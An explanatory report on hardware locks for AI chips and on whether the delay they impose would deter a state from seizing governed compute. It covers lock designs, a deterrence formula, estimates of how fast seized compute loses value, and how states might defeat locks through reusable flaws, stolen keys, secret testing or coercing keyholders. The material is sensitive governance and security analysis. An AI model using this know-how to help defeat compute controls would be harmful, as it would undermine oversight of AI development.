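# Does anticipated delay deter states from seizing governed AI compute?

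## What is governed AI compute, and how could a state seize it?

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, along with the chips and data centres that supply it. Governed compute is compute whose use depends on rules or approvals that the party holding it cannot change alone. The main proposals would build a lock into each advanced AI chip that stops the chip, or limits what it computes, unless it receives a valid approval. In the more ambitious versions, several states would hold the cryptographic keys needed for approval, and no state could run or repurpose the chips without the cooperation of some of the others.

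A state could still send soldiers or officials into a data centre and take the chips. It would then have to defeat or replace the locks, which takes time, and other states would probably notice. That prospect might discourage the attempt, or lead the state to prepare in secret first. Nobody has observed a state making this choice, because no chips with such locks are in service.

### Why chips are a point of control

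A frontier AI model (one at the leading edge of capability) is trained on hundreds or thousands of specialised processors working together on one calculation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. They must constantly exchange intermediate results, so operators usually house them together in large buildings with fast links, large power supplies and cooling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

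Unlike data and algorithms, chips are hard to copy and easy to see. A large training run needs facilities that draw a lot of power, a government can stop a seller from shipping the hardware, and an auditor can count operations as a rough measure of what a system might be able to do. Production is also concentrated. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities made chips at the more advanced sizes (below 14 nanometres), with TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude from this that governments should track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on finding secret data centres afterwards.

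This control has gaps. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections, so training depends less on a large single site than it did. Any scheme will also leave some chips unlocked, and a state with enough of them has less reason to seize locked ones.

### How a lock would work

The simpler of two leading designs comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, who proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, or "security blocks", across each chip. Every block works as a dead man's switch: it stops the chip unless it has recently received permission to continue. An "off" signal would be useless against a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, so the design makes "off" the default. Permission works like this:

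1. A block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises use.
2. The authoriser signs that nonce with a private key. The signed message is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. An old licence fails this check, because it carries the wrong nonce.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation then subtracts one.
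5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the piece of logic that it controls, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

A chip with a few dead blocks produces faulty results, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working logic beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. The main version of the block stores no secret, so an attacker who opened the chip would find no key.

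The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a state that seizes the chips can use what remains from the last licence, perhaps a few days' worth, only if it keeps the machines running. If it unplugs the chips to move them, it loses that allowance.

The other design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It places the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect all the traffic. This allows rules that do more than turn the chip on or off. For instance, the guarantee processor could block any training run above a certain size, or require a time-limited operating licence only for such runs.

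The enclosure guards against physical attack. If its sensors detect an intrusion, it wipes the secrets on both processors, including the private key the device uses to prove its identity. Its makers could also design it to blow many microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the AI chip. The detection system is separate from the guarantee processor, and nobody can trigger it remotely. This protects the owner against sabotage, but it also means that the other keyholders could not remotely destroy seized chips. They could only stop renewing approval and rely on the enclosure's response if somebody opened it.

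Under a multilateral version of FlexHEG, a rule change would arrive as a firmware update. Each keyholder would examine and sign the update, and the guarantee processor would install it only if it carried enough valid signatures. Cryptographers call this a k of n arrangement, meaning that signatures from any k of the n keyholders suffice. If five states hold one key each and the chips require three signatures, a state that seizes chips and still has its own key needs two more signatures. Any three of the five states (n − k + 1 in general) can block an update by refusing to sign.

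Raising k to five would force the seizer to persuade all four other states to sign, but then any one state could switch off everyone's chips by withholding its signature. Petrie and colleagues leave open who must sign, with options ranging from the owner alone to a quorum of states. Petrie also suggests a quorum for the keys that sign licences in the off-switch design.

A state that seized chips could try to keep the old rules by refusing updates. To limit this, FlexHEG's guarantee processor could require a fresh update at an adjustable interval, such as every three months. Without one, it would stop the chip or drop it to a restrictive baseline, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. With a three-month interval, a chip seized the day after an update could keep doing permitted work for nearly three months. Licences that last only days would end that work within a week.

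### What exists in late 2026

Neither design has been built. In April 2026, Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms and rated off-switches and flexHEG as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Approval by several keyholders got the lowest grade, "speculative". Ansari found no prototype for it, and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what happens when a keyholder fails to respond. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. On those figures, if work began at the end of 2026, enough of the chips would be in use between 2032 and 2034.

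Some of the components are already sold commercially. The H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, starts up only with signed firmware, and can issue signed reports about its own condition. Intel sells a product that unlocks processor features by licence. Nobody has shown that such parts hold up against a state with the chips in its own laboratory, as a later section discusses.

Location checks, by contrast, are in use. Nvidia introduced a service now known as Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025), said it had no kill switch. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a wider export-compliance programme. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the programme will make the service compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", specialist firms that rent out AI chips.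 The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes the service as a light program on the customer's own servers, with no GPS unit or remote off-switch in the chip. A state that took over a data centre could remove the program. Nvidia would see the reports stop, so the program might help reveal a seizure, but it would not slow one down.

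American legislation is moving in the same direction. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The chip industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December congressional leaders had cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

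The act would locate chips but not disable them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster intends to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify an operating licence before connecting. That would be a lock in the sense used here, though presumably only the US government would hold the key.

### What a seizer can take, and what it wants

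An army can seize a data centre's building, chips and power supply, detain its engineers, and perhaps find a key in a safe. Its aim would generally be to train a model of its choosing or to run one at scale. With today's chips, whoever controls the building and has competent staff can run the machines. Locks are meant to make this harder, because engineers can repair a cluster but cannot sign a licence unless one of them is a keyholder.

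Keys differ from buildings as targets because a thief may be able to copy one without anybody noticing. In Petrie's analysis, an attacker who steals the private authorisation key bypasses the off-switch. This risk is the reason for the quorum and for the suggestion that different batches of chips should use different keys. The opposite danger is that somebody destroys every copy of a key, which would permanently disable the chips for everyone. Petrie's remedy is to keep backups in several countries or regions, but each backup gives a thief another place to steal the key from.

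A state that seizes chips may also be able to use only some of them. The off-switch design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A state that unlocked a few hundred might be able to run an existing model on them, but it would need far more to train a new frontier model.

Expected delay can matter only to a state that wants to use the chips it seizes, and there are other reasons to seize them. A state may want to deprive a rival of the chips or hold them as a bargaining counter, and it achieves either aim on the first day, even if the chips are locked. It may also want a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, which it could copy and run elsewhere. FlexHEG could keep weights encrypted so that only chosen devices could read them, a protection separate from the licence.

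### Three possible seizers

Seizure by a state that hosts foreign-owned chips most resembles an ordinary expropriation. The host controls the site, the electricity and the police. But it probably did not help design the chips, it relies on foreign suppliers for spares, and most or all of the keyholders are abroad and out of its reach. Petrie and colleagues have such a state in mind when they suggest that exporting governments could require tamper response as a precaution.

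A major power that seizes compute on its own soil is in a much stronger position than a small host country. It is probably a keyholder. Its companies may have designed the chips, and Petrie warns that such a state may have been involved in manufacturing them or may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography. If it has advanced chip factories, it can also go back to producing chips without locks, which the flexHEG proposal acknowledges it cannot prevent. Other states would also have fewer ways to stop it.

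The third seizer is a ruler who takes domestic compute to hold on to power, against the country's own courts, legislature or companies. Petrie's threat model covers a clandestine non-state project with about $1 billion to spend and, as the harder case, a nation state that openly tries to unlock chips. It does not cover a ruler who can arrest the keyholders. Keys held by domestic institutions would give little protection against such a ruler, and foreign keys would matter more. The ruler may also need less compute, because running existing models for surveillance or propaganda takes fewer chips than training new ones. The relevant period is the time the opposition needs to organise.

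### Delay and exposure: an example

Suppose a data centre in country A holds 50,000 locked chips, whose licences need signatures from three of five states. One night A's army occupies the site. This is an open seizure, meaning that others notice at once that A has taken control. The staff cut the power as they leave, every usage allowance falls to zero, and the other keyholders refuse to sign. A's engineers need ten months to get a useful number of chips working. Those ten months are the delay, the time from the seizure until the compute does useful work for A. They are also a period of exposure, in which others know of the attempt and can act against it with sanctions, sabotage or force.

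Suppose that three years earlier A had bought two hundred chips of the same model through a front company and practised on them in a secret laboratory until it found a method that worked. This is a covert route, meaning hidden preparation to defeat, avoid or replace the locks. Stockpiling chips without locks would also count. The army moves in on the same night as before, but this time the chips are working after three weeks. A has still worked for three years to get past the locks, but the other states have only three weeks to respond. If their spies found the laboratory earlier, the exposure began on the day they found it.

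## How could expected delay change a state's decision?

Before country A sends its army into the data centre, its leaders would presumably compare two options. They could take the chips and spend ten months getting them to work, or leave the chips alone and keep whatever the agreement gives them. Most theories of deterrence describe a comparison of this sort. In *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, Schaub (2009) describes a state that weights each outcome it expects from defiance by its probability, adds up the results, and does the same for compliance. Deterrence works if compliance has the higher total.

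### Denial and punishment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described two ways to change that comparison, first in a 1959 monograph and then in his book *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961). Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making a state expect it to fail or yield little, while deterrence by punishment makes the state expect to be hurt in return. During the Cold War, ground forces that could block a Soviet advance provided deterrence by denial, and the threat of a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union provided deterrence by punishment. In Schaub's terms, denial lowers the benefits of defiance and punishment raises its costs.

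Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, draws on the 1959 text to compare resistance by troops with nuclear retaliation, based on how likely each is and how much damage it would do. An attacker can be fairly sure that troops in its path will resist, and it can estimate its losses, which are limited. Nuclear retaliation would do far more damage, but the attacker may doubt that the defender would retaliate, since the defender could expect a strike in return.

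A lock resembles the troops in the attacker's path, because the other keyholders can resist simply by withholding their signatures. A threat to bomb the data centre or cut off trade depends on whether governments are willing to carry it out when the time comes. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* similarly contrasts brute force, which succeeds when it is used, with the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve. A threat of sanctions can influence only a state that knows about it. A lock would stop even a seizer who had never heard of it, but it must be known in advance to deter. A later section compares known locks with secret ones.

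Later writers have broadened the idea of denial in ways that bring it closer to delay. Joseph Nye, in his 2017 article *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, argues that a defence can deter by using up an attacker's resources and time, even if the best attackers eventually get through. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, sort denial by when it takes effect: before the attacker has the means to attack, after it launches the attack but before the attack reaches the target, during the fighting, or after the damage. They use "operational paralysis" for the case in which an attack has started but is stuck. A state that has seized the building but cannot run the chips is in much the same position, except that it may eventually get them running.

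That exception is why delay is neither denial nor punishment by itself. If A waited ten months, lost nothing in the meantime and then got everything it wanted, its seizure would have succeeded and nobody would have hurt it. The wait matters because of what can happen during it, and there are three main possibilities:

- The prize can lose value, as the hardware ages and rivals advance. This is a form of denial, because the seizer ends up with less.
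- Other states, or opponents at home, can stop the attempt. They might cut the power supply, sabotage the site, strike it, or force the government to hand the chips back. This is also denial.
- Other states can punish the attempt, for instance with sanctions or by seizing assets abroad.

One action may do several of these at once. An embargo on spare parts, for example, hurts the seizer's economy and slows its engineers. Yamashita quotes Snyder himself as saying that nobody can draw an absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment. The practical difference is that stopping and punishing require governments to make decisions under pressure, while the loss of value requires only that AI developers elsewhere keep working.

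### An illustrative model

A short formula shows how these effects combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose a state seizes the chips openly if

V·exp(−(s+d)T) − K(1−exp(−sT)) − C > B

where

- V is the value of using the compute immediately
- T is the expected delay in months
- s is the stopping rate, roughly the chance per month that others halt the attempt
- d is the decay rate, roughly the share of the prize's value lost per month
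- K is the loss the state suffers if others stop it
- C is the upfront cost of the seizure
- B is the value of complying.

The expression exp(−sT) is the chance that nobody has stopped the attempt by month T. It falls by the same percentage each month. The first term is the prize, reduced by decay and by the chance of being stopped before reaching it. The second term is the expected loss from being stopped.

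If V = 100, K = 50, C = 5, B = 20, s = 0.10 and d = 0.05, seizure with a one-month delay is worth about 76, compared with 20 for complying. With a six-month delay, seizure is worth about 13, so the state does better to comply. The break-even delay is just over five months.

With a six-month delay, the state starts from a prize of 100 and loses about 26 to decay. It loses another 33 because other states have a 45% chance of stopping it before the chips work. The punishment for being stopped subtracts 23, and the upfront cost subtracts 5. More than half of the total loss therefore comes from what other states do.

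If nobody would use the delay to try to stop the seizure (s = 0), the break-even delay rises to about 28 months. K drops out too, because the state incurs it only if stopped. If the prize also keeps its value (d = 0), the seizure is worth 95 after any delay, so no lock can deter it.

Punishment and delay also strengthen each other. If the lock delays the seizer by only one month, there is less than a 10% chance of stopping it in time, so deterrence would require a loss K of about 640, more than six times the value of the prize. The required loss falls to about 150 with a three-month delay and about 35 with a six-month delay. Other states could credibly threaten a loss of 35 far more easily than a loss of 640.

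The closest published formula to this one is in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019). In that model, an aggressor multiplies the benefit of winning by the chance of winning, subtracts its losses from fighting, and compares the result with what it gets from the status quo. Denial lowers the chance of winning, and punishment raises the losses. Nakao assumes that the stronger side in a war has a disproportionate advantage, so a small amount of denial barely changes the outcome, and a weak defender does better to put all its resources into punishment. Similarly, a lock that causes only a few weeks of delay would not change the decision in the example above, and the other states would have to rely on threats.

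B, the benefit of restraint, deserves as much attention as the lock. Schaub remarks that the deterrence literature has neglected it, although American military doctrine now aims, among other things, to make restraint acceptable to an adversary. For governed compute, B would include the state's share of the approved computing, its trade with the other keyholders and its confidence that they will not cut it off. Nye calls this kind of dependence entanglement, meaning that an attack hurts the attacker because it damages something the attacker also relies on. He also includes norms, because violating them damages a state's reputation.

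If complying is worth nothing (B = 0), the break-even delay in the example rises from about five months to nearly eight. If complying is a burden (B = −20), it is about eleven months. Keyholders who use their signatures to pressure a member state would therefore need stronger locks to deter it from seizing the compute. Nye describes a historical parallel in which the American embargo before Pearl Harbor led Japan's leaders to fear that their country would be strangled if they did not take a great risk.

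### How fast would seized compute lose value?

At a decay rate of 0.05, the prize loses half its value in about 14 months. Whether that is realistic depends on what the state wants the chips for.

Suppose first that the state wants to train models better than anyone can get for free. The best evidence on how long such an advantage lasts is the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI published an estimate of this gap based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

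Their test is generous to open models. They re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the rounds. When they instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. They warn that even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies do not always release their best models.

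Other estimates of the gap are both lower and higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open models trail by about seven months. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks indicate. On Epoch's scores, open models trailed by eight points on average. OpenAI's flagship models gained about that much between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so a rough estimate of the gap is a little over eight months.

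A range of four to eight months seems reasonable, then, for how long a frontier capability stays exclusive. Turning this into a decay rate takes a further assumption. If the prize loses half its value in the time that open models take to catch up, the break-even delays look like this, with the other numbers unchanged:

| Time for the prize to lose half its value | Decay rate d | Break-even if s = 0.10 | Break-even if s = 0 |
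|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.17 | 3.4 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 0.12 | 4.1 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 0.09 | 4.5 months | 16 months |
| 14 months (the original example) | 0.05 | 5.3 months | 28 months |
| Never | 0 | 6.9 months | No delay deters |

If others are likely to stop the attempt, the decay rate makes only a modest difference, with the break-even varying from about three and a half to seven months across the whole range of rates. If nobody would act, the break-even depends entirely on the decay rate.

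Growth in computing power suggests a similar rate. By Ansari's figure, the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months, so the share of a frontier training run that a fixed stock of chips can supply halves in the same time. Developers are also learning to train comparable models with less compute. According to the data behind Epoch's estimate, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open model Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative, so the ratio is rough. Still, if rivals can nearly match last year's frontier with a tenth of the chips, a seized data centre that sits idle for half a year gives its new owner less of an advantage.

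None of these figures measures how much a state would lose while its seized chips were locked. The gap shows how quickly the companies that release open models follow the leaders, and those companies have working chips throughout. The state could also download the latest open model once it got the chips running, so it wouldn't have to start from where it stood on the day of the seizure. The decay applies only to what the seized compute adds beyond what everyone else can get.

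Seized compute loses value much more slowly for a state that only wants to run existing models. A ruler who takes domestic compute for surveillance or propaganda may not care whether foreign companies have better models. After ten months in storage, the chips would still run the same model and could probably run a better one. The best open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 142 on Epoch's index in May 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored almost 152 in April 2026. For this ruler, d may be close to zero, or slightly negative until the hardware starts to fail. Expected delay would then deter the ruler only if courts, soldiers or protesters were likely to use it to act before the system was running.

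### Why fast progress cuts both ways

Faster AI progress increases what the seizer loses with each month of delay, but it may not make locks a better deterrent, because it may also make any lead more valuable. If a few months' advantage in AI gives a state better weapons, or lets it speed up its own research, then V rises along with d.

Suppose faster progress doubles V to 200 and d to 0.10. If nobody would act to stop the seizure, the break-even delay falls from 28 months to 21, so a given delay deters more. With a stopping rate of 0.10, however, the break-even delay rises from 5.3 months to 6.9, so a given delay deters less. This is because most of the seizer's risk then comes from other states, so faster decay adds little to it, while the doubled prize justifies accepting more.

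The value of complying may change too. If the state's legitimate share of AI also doubles in value (B = 40), the break-even with a stopping rate of 0.10 falls back to about 5.5 months. Whether fast progress weakens deterrence depends partly on how widely the keyholders share its benefits. A state that expects to fall further behind while it complies will find seizure more attractive, even if the lock is just as strong.

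### Where the model could mislead

The formula treats the state as one decision-maker who weighs everything on a single scale, but governments contain people with different interests. Nye describes how China's army urged the government in 2009 to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. A decision to seize chips might similarly depend on whether the leader listened to the generals or the finance ministry, who might view K quite differently.

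Leaders may also want something from the seizure that does not require working chips. Schaub contrasts states that act to influence other countries with those that act mainly to unite their own public or keep a leader in power. A leader with domestic aims gets much of the benefit on the day the army moves in, when television shows soldiers guarding the nation's computers. If that display is worth 20 in the example, the break-even rises from about five months to nearly eight. Emotion may matter as well. Zilincik and Sweijs argue that denial works partly through despondency and resignation, which this kind of formula omits.

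The constant stopping rate is probably the least realistic assumption. Governments need time to agree on a response, but their attention may also fade. Suppose the stopping rate is zero for three months and 0.20 per month after that. A lock that holds for three months leaves the seizure worth 81, because the chips are working before any government acts. If the rate is instead 0.20 for the first three months and zero afterward, the same lock leaves the seizure worth just under 20, which is low enough to deter it. The average rate over six months is 0.10 in both cases. A short delay is therefore more likely to deter a seizure if governments prepare sanctions and other responses in advance.

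The length of the delay may affect the stopping rate. States may consider an air strike if they believe they have three weeks, but begin with talks if they believe they have a year. A stronger lock could then lengthen the delay but also slow the response, which would remove some of the added deterrence.

The formula also allows only open seizure or compliance, but blocked attackers often look for another way. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan's review of a book on deterrence by denial, compares that strategy to securing a parked car, which makes thieves more likely to turn to easier targets. A state might buy unlocked chips or work on the locks in secret first, and a later section adds that choice to the model.

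Finally, the people involved would not know these values. In Nakao's model, the defender does not know how much the aggressor values the status quo, so it can lower the risk of war but cannot be sure of preventing it. The other keyholders would be in the same position. If they think B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, they would put the chance of a seizure at 56% with a five-month delay, 33% with six months and 12% with seven. On this view, an extra month is useful even if nobody knows the break-even point.

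The seizer's uncertainty about the delay weakens deterrence. Suppose A's engineers think they are equally likely to need one month or eleven. The average is six months, and A would be deterred if it knew the delay would be six months. But success after one month is worth 76 to A, and success after eleven is worth about −19. The average payoff is roughly 29, so a government that decides by the average would seize the chips. A cautious government might worry more about the bad case, while an optimistic one would put more weight on the chance of quick success. The optimistic government might also plan to give the chips back if the first few months went badly.

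## How long would the locks hold, and what would a state believe about them?

The delays in country A's example, ten months and a range of one to eleven months, were invented. There seems to be no published test or expert estimate, in weeks or months, of how long a lock would hold against a state with the chips in its own laboratory. Nobody has built either of the leading designs, so they can't be tested yet. Engineers have published judgements about whether a state could break a lock at all, and how hard it would be to repeat that on thousands of chips.

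### What designers and reviewers claim

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat it, and tamper-resistant if some attackers can afford to defeat it but others can't. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't stop the attack.

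The designers of flexHEG do not claim that it would be tamper-proof against a state. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says that states can probably compromise the best secure enclosures available today, and that the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate. A companion report on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), accepts that early enclosures could not be considered perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access.

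The closest existing products are small devices that protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken them, but their makers disclose little about how they work. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the current standard was not written explicitly with state attackers in mind. Ansari recounts how researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in security hardware already on sale.

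O'Gara and colleagues report that engineers have not extensively tested these protections on AI chips, so it is also unclear how well they would work there. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must release heat while still keeping attackers out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with security experts, is more pessimistic about locks inside the chip. It predicts that, without a major effort, these locks will probably have unfixable design flaws that let users bypass them. The warning applies most to complex mechanisms, so a simple off-switch may be less vulnerable than a lock that inspects what the chip computes. But Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors per security block in Petrie's off-switch design are enough for all the protections a block needs.

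The range of 18 months to four years mentioned earlier is development time, not an estimate of how long a lock would hold. Petrie calculates that an attacker making one guess per second would need "approximately 1 year" to guess a valid licence for a backup version of the security block that uses no cryptography, after five years of earlier licences had revealed half of the block's secret. This calculation does not cover a laboratory that works on the circuit directly, so it is not a general estimate of how long a lock would hold either.

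Research on anti-tamper hardware has made little progress in two years. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) listed such hardware among the unsolved problems, and in July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still described protection against states as an active area of research.

Ansari therefore proposes a lower standard for states. Tampering with the lock should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as international nuclear inspectors aim to detect the diversion of material but cannot physically prevent it. This makes sense for a state that wants to cheat in secret, because the evidence makes exposure more likely. But a lock that met only this standard would not delay a state that had sent its army into a data centre, since that state would already have revealed itself.

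### Labour on each chip or one reusable flaw

The best argument for expecting a long delay is that physical attacks are slow to repeat. Ansari accepts that a state could alter individual chips in a specialised laboratory but considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of them. Petrie's off-switch relies on the same difficulty by putting thousands of security blocks on each chip.

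Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They think a state openly breaching a treaty might put thousands of experts to work on breaking the locks. If those experts found a flaw in the lock's logic, they might be able to exploit it on every chip the state held. If they found a physical weakness, they could set up a production line to unlock the chips. Its speed would depend on the equipment available, the time each chip took and the share of attempts that succeeded.

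A simple formula separates these cases:

T = R + N/(r·q)

Here T is the delay in months, R is the time needed to find a working method, N is the number of working chips the state needs, r is the number of chips it can process per month, and q is the share that survive. Suppose A needs four months to find a method and then runs 50 workstations around the clock. If each workstation takes 20 hours per chip and every chip survives, A can unlock 1,800 chips a month. A reusable flaw would instead unlock any number of chips within days of its discovery.

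| Working chips needed | Delay with labour on each chip | Delay with one reusable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.3 months | about 4 months |
| 10,000 | 9.6 months | about 4 months |
| 50,000 | 32 months | about 4 months |

Suppose A needs 10,000 chips. With the payoffs from the earlier example, complying is worth 20. Seizure is worth about −12 if A must break the lock on each chip separately, and about 33 if it finds a flaw it can reuse across chips. Whether the lock deters A therefore depends on which kind of weakness A expects to find.

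A could also find its method before the seizure, as in the earlier example of the secret laboratory. If every chip needs labour, this saves four months but leaves more than five months of work, because A cannot start on the chips until it has seized them. If the flaw is reusable, preparing early cuts the delay to a few days. A stolen signing key would have the same effect, as would a secret weakness that a state had planted during design or manufacture. Ansari considers such planted weaknesses a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips.

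Having to work on each chip separately does not guarantee a long delay. Once A had a method, it could process 10,000 chips in about 17 days with 500 workstations. Petrie and Aarne note that engineers could deploy a lock faster by sealing a whole rack instead of each chip, but an attacker who opened one enclosure would then have access to many chips. With 72 chips in a rack, A would have to open only 139 enclosures to get 10,000 chips.

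An enclosure that destroys its chip when someone opens it lengthens the delay. If half of A's attempts fail, getting 10,000 working chips takes 11 months of labour instead of five and a half, and A can never unlock more than half of the chips it seized.

Designers can also limit how many chips a single flaw would unlock. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the chips' designs, so that an attack on one design leaves the others locked. The number of designs would have to be fairly large, because if A's 50,000 chips were split equally among four, one flaw would still unlock 12,500.

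O'Gara and colleagues add that chip owners upgrade every two or three years, so attackers must start again if each generation fixes the flaws of the last. This would hinder a state still looking for a flaw. But a state that had already found one would have a reason to seize the chips before they were replaced, and it could then refuse any update that fixed the flaw.

### How a state would form its estimate

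A lock deters through the delay a government expects, which may be quite different from the delay it would actually face. There seems to be no direct evidence on how leaders would estimate this delay, but some likely influences are clear.

The most reliable information would come from private tests. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that the lock has a reusable flaw. Without testing, it values a seizure at about 6 and complies. It would seize the compute only if it put the chance above 70%. Now suppose A's engineers first examine some of its own chips and will find the flaw if there is one. If they find it, the research is already done, the remaining delay is a few days, and a seizure is worth more than 90. Testing has raised the chance of a seizure from zero to 40% without the other keyholders knowing.

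As a partial remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log when they are switched on and off, and that inspectors ask owners to explain any gaps. This would make it harder to experiment on registered chips, though not on chips that a state had bought through a front company.

A government learns much less from a failed test than from a successful one. If A's engineers find no weakness in a year, the lock may be strong, or they may need another year, better equipment or a spy inside the company that designed it. The head of the laboratory also has an interest in saying that success is close, because that keeps the laboratory funded.

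Advice may become more optimistic on its way to the leader. Suppose the engineers put the chance of a reusable flaw at 40%, but the officials who brief the leader know he wants the chips and report 80%. He would then value a seizure at about 24 and order it, although the lock is no weaker. Leaders also misjudge the length of wars, as the next section describes, where they at least have earlier wars to learn from. Engineers who expect to be blamed for a failure, or who oppose the seizure, might instead exaggerate the difficulty.

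A leader may also plan to get around the lock without breaking it, for example by coercing the other keyholders. Suppose the chips need three of five signatures, A holds one key, and its leader thinks each of the other four states has a 30% chance of giving in to threats within a month. If those chances are independent, A has about a 35% chance of getting the two signatures it needs. If the chips need four signatures, the chance falls to about 8%. The chances are probably not independent, because a single threat of war could sway several governments at once. A leader who expects the keyholders to give in will not care much how strong the enclosure is.

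A major power with its own chip factories could instead build replacement chips. Designing and manufacturing new chips usually takes years, but the state could start in advance, perhaps by removing the lock from a design it already had. The delay it expects is how long it thinks the fastest route would take, so strengthening the enclosure stops adding to that delay once the state thinks replacement would be quicker.

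### What could make a long delay believable

Aarne and Petrie favour open designs, partly because the most likely attackers are member states, which would presumably know how the system worked anyway. An open design would let A's engineers check the cryptography and confirm that the lock does not depend on a secret that a spy could steal. They could confirm less about the enclosure, because physical protection is a less established science than cryptography and is harder to verify mathematically. Publishing test results is a separate question, which a later section considers.

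Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rival blocs could build the enclosures for each other's chips. Each bloc would then know that its locks were built by a rival with a strong incentive to make them hard to break. That is good evidence that the rival tried to build strong locks, but it might still have made a mistake.

Independent attack trials would test the locks directly. The same report proposes giving researchers randomly selected devices, paying rewards for flaws they find, and authorising specific groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the production process. Failed attacks would show that the lock can withstand teams of that size and skill for that long. But even if 20 similar teams all failed, each team's chance of success could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. A state could also assign far more people than any of those teams had.

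A government would probably find its own agency's failure to break the locks more convincing than anyone else's. This helps deterrence, since the state that might seize the chips is the one that must believe in the delay. Other governments would have less reason to trust the agency's report, because an agency that had found a way to unlock 50,000 chips might well keep the method secret and forgo the reward.

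Published accounts of successful attacks could help too, if they included the hours spent, the equipment used and the number of chips destroyed. Suppose a skilled team opened one chip after three weeks on a single workstation. At that rate, 50 workstations would need more than eleven years to unlock 10,000 chips, so the break would support a claim of long delay. A reusable flaw would refute the claim for every chip that shared it. A record that includes some breaks may also be more believable than a spotless one, because it shows that people are trying to break the locks and that nobody is hiding the results. Having a team try to unlock a hundred chips in a row would be even more informative, because it would show how much faster the work becomes with practice and how many chips survive.

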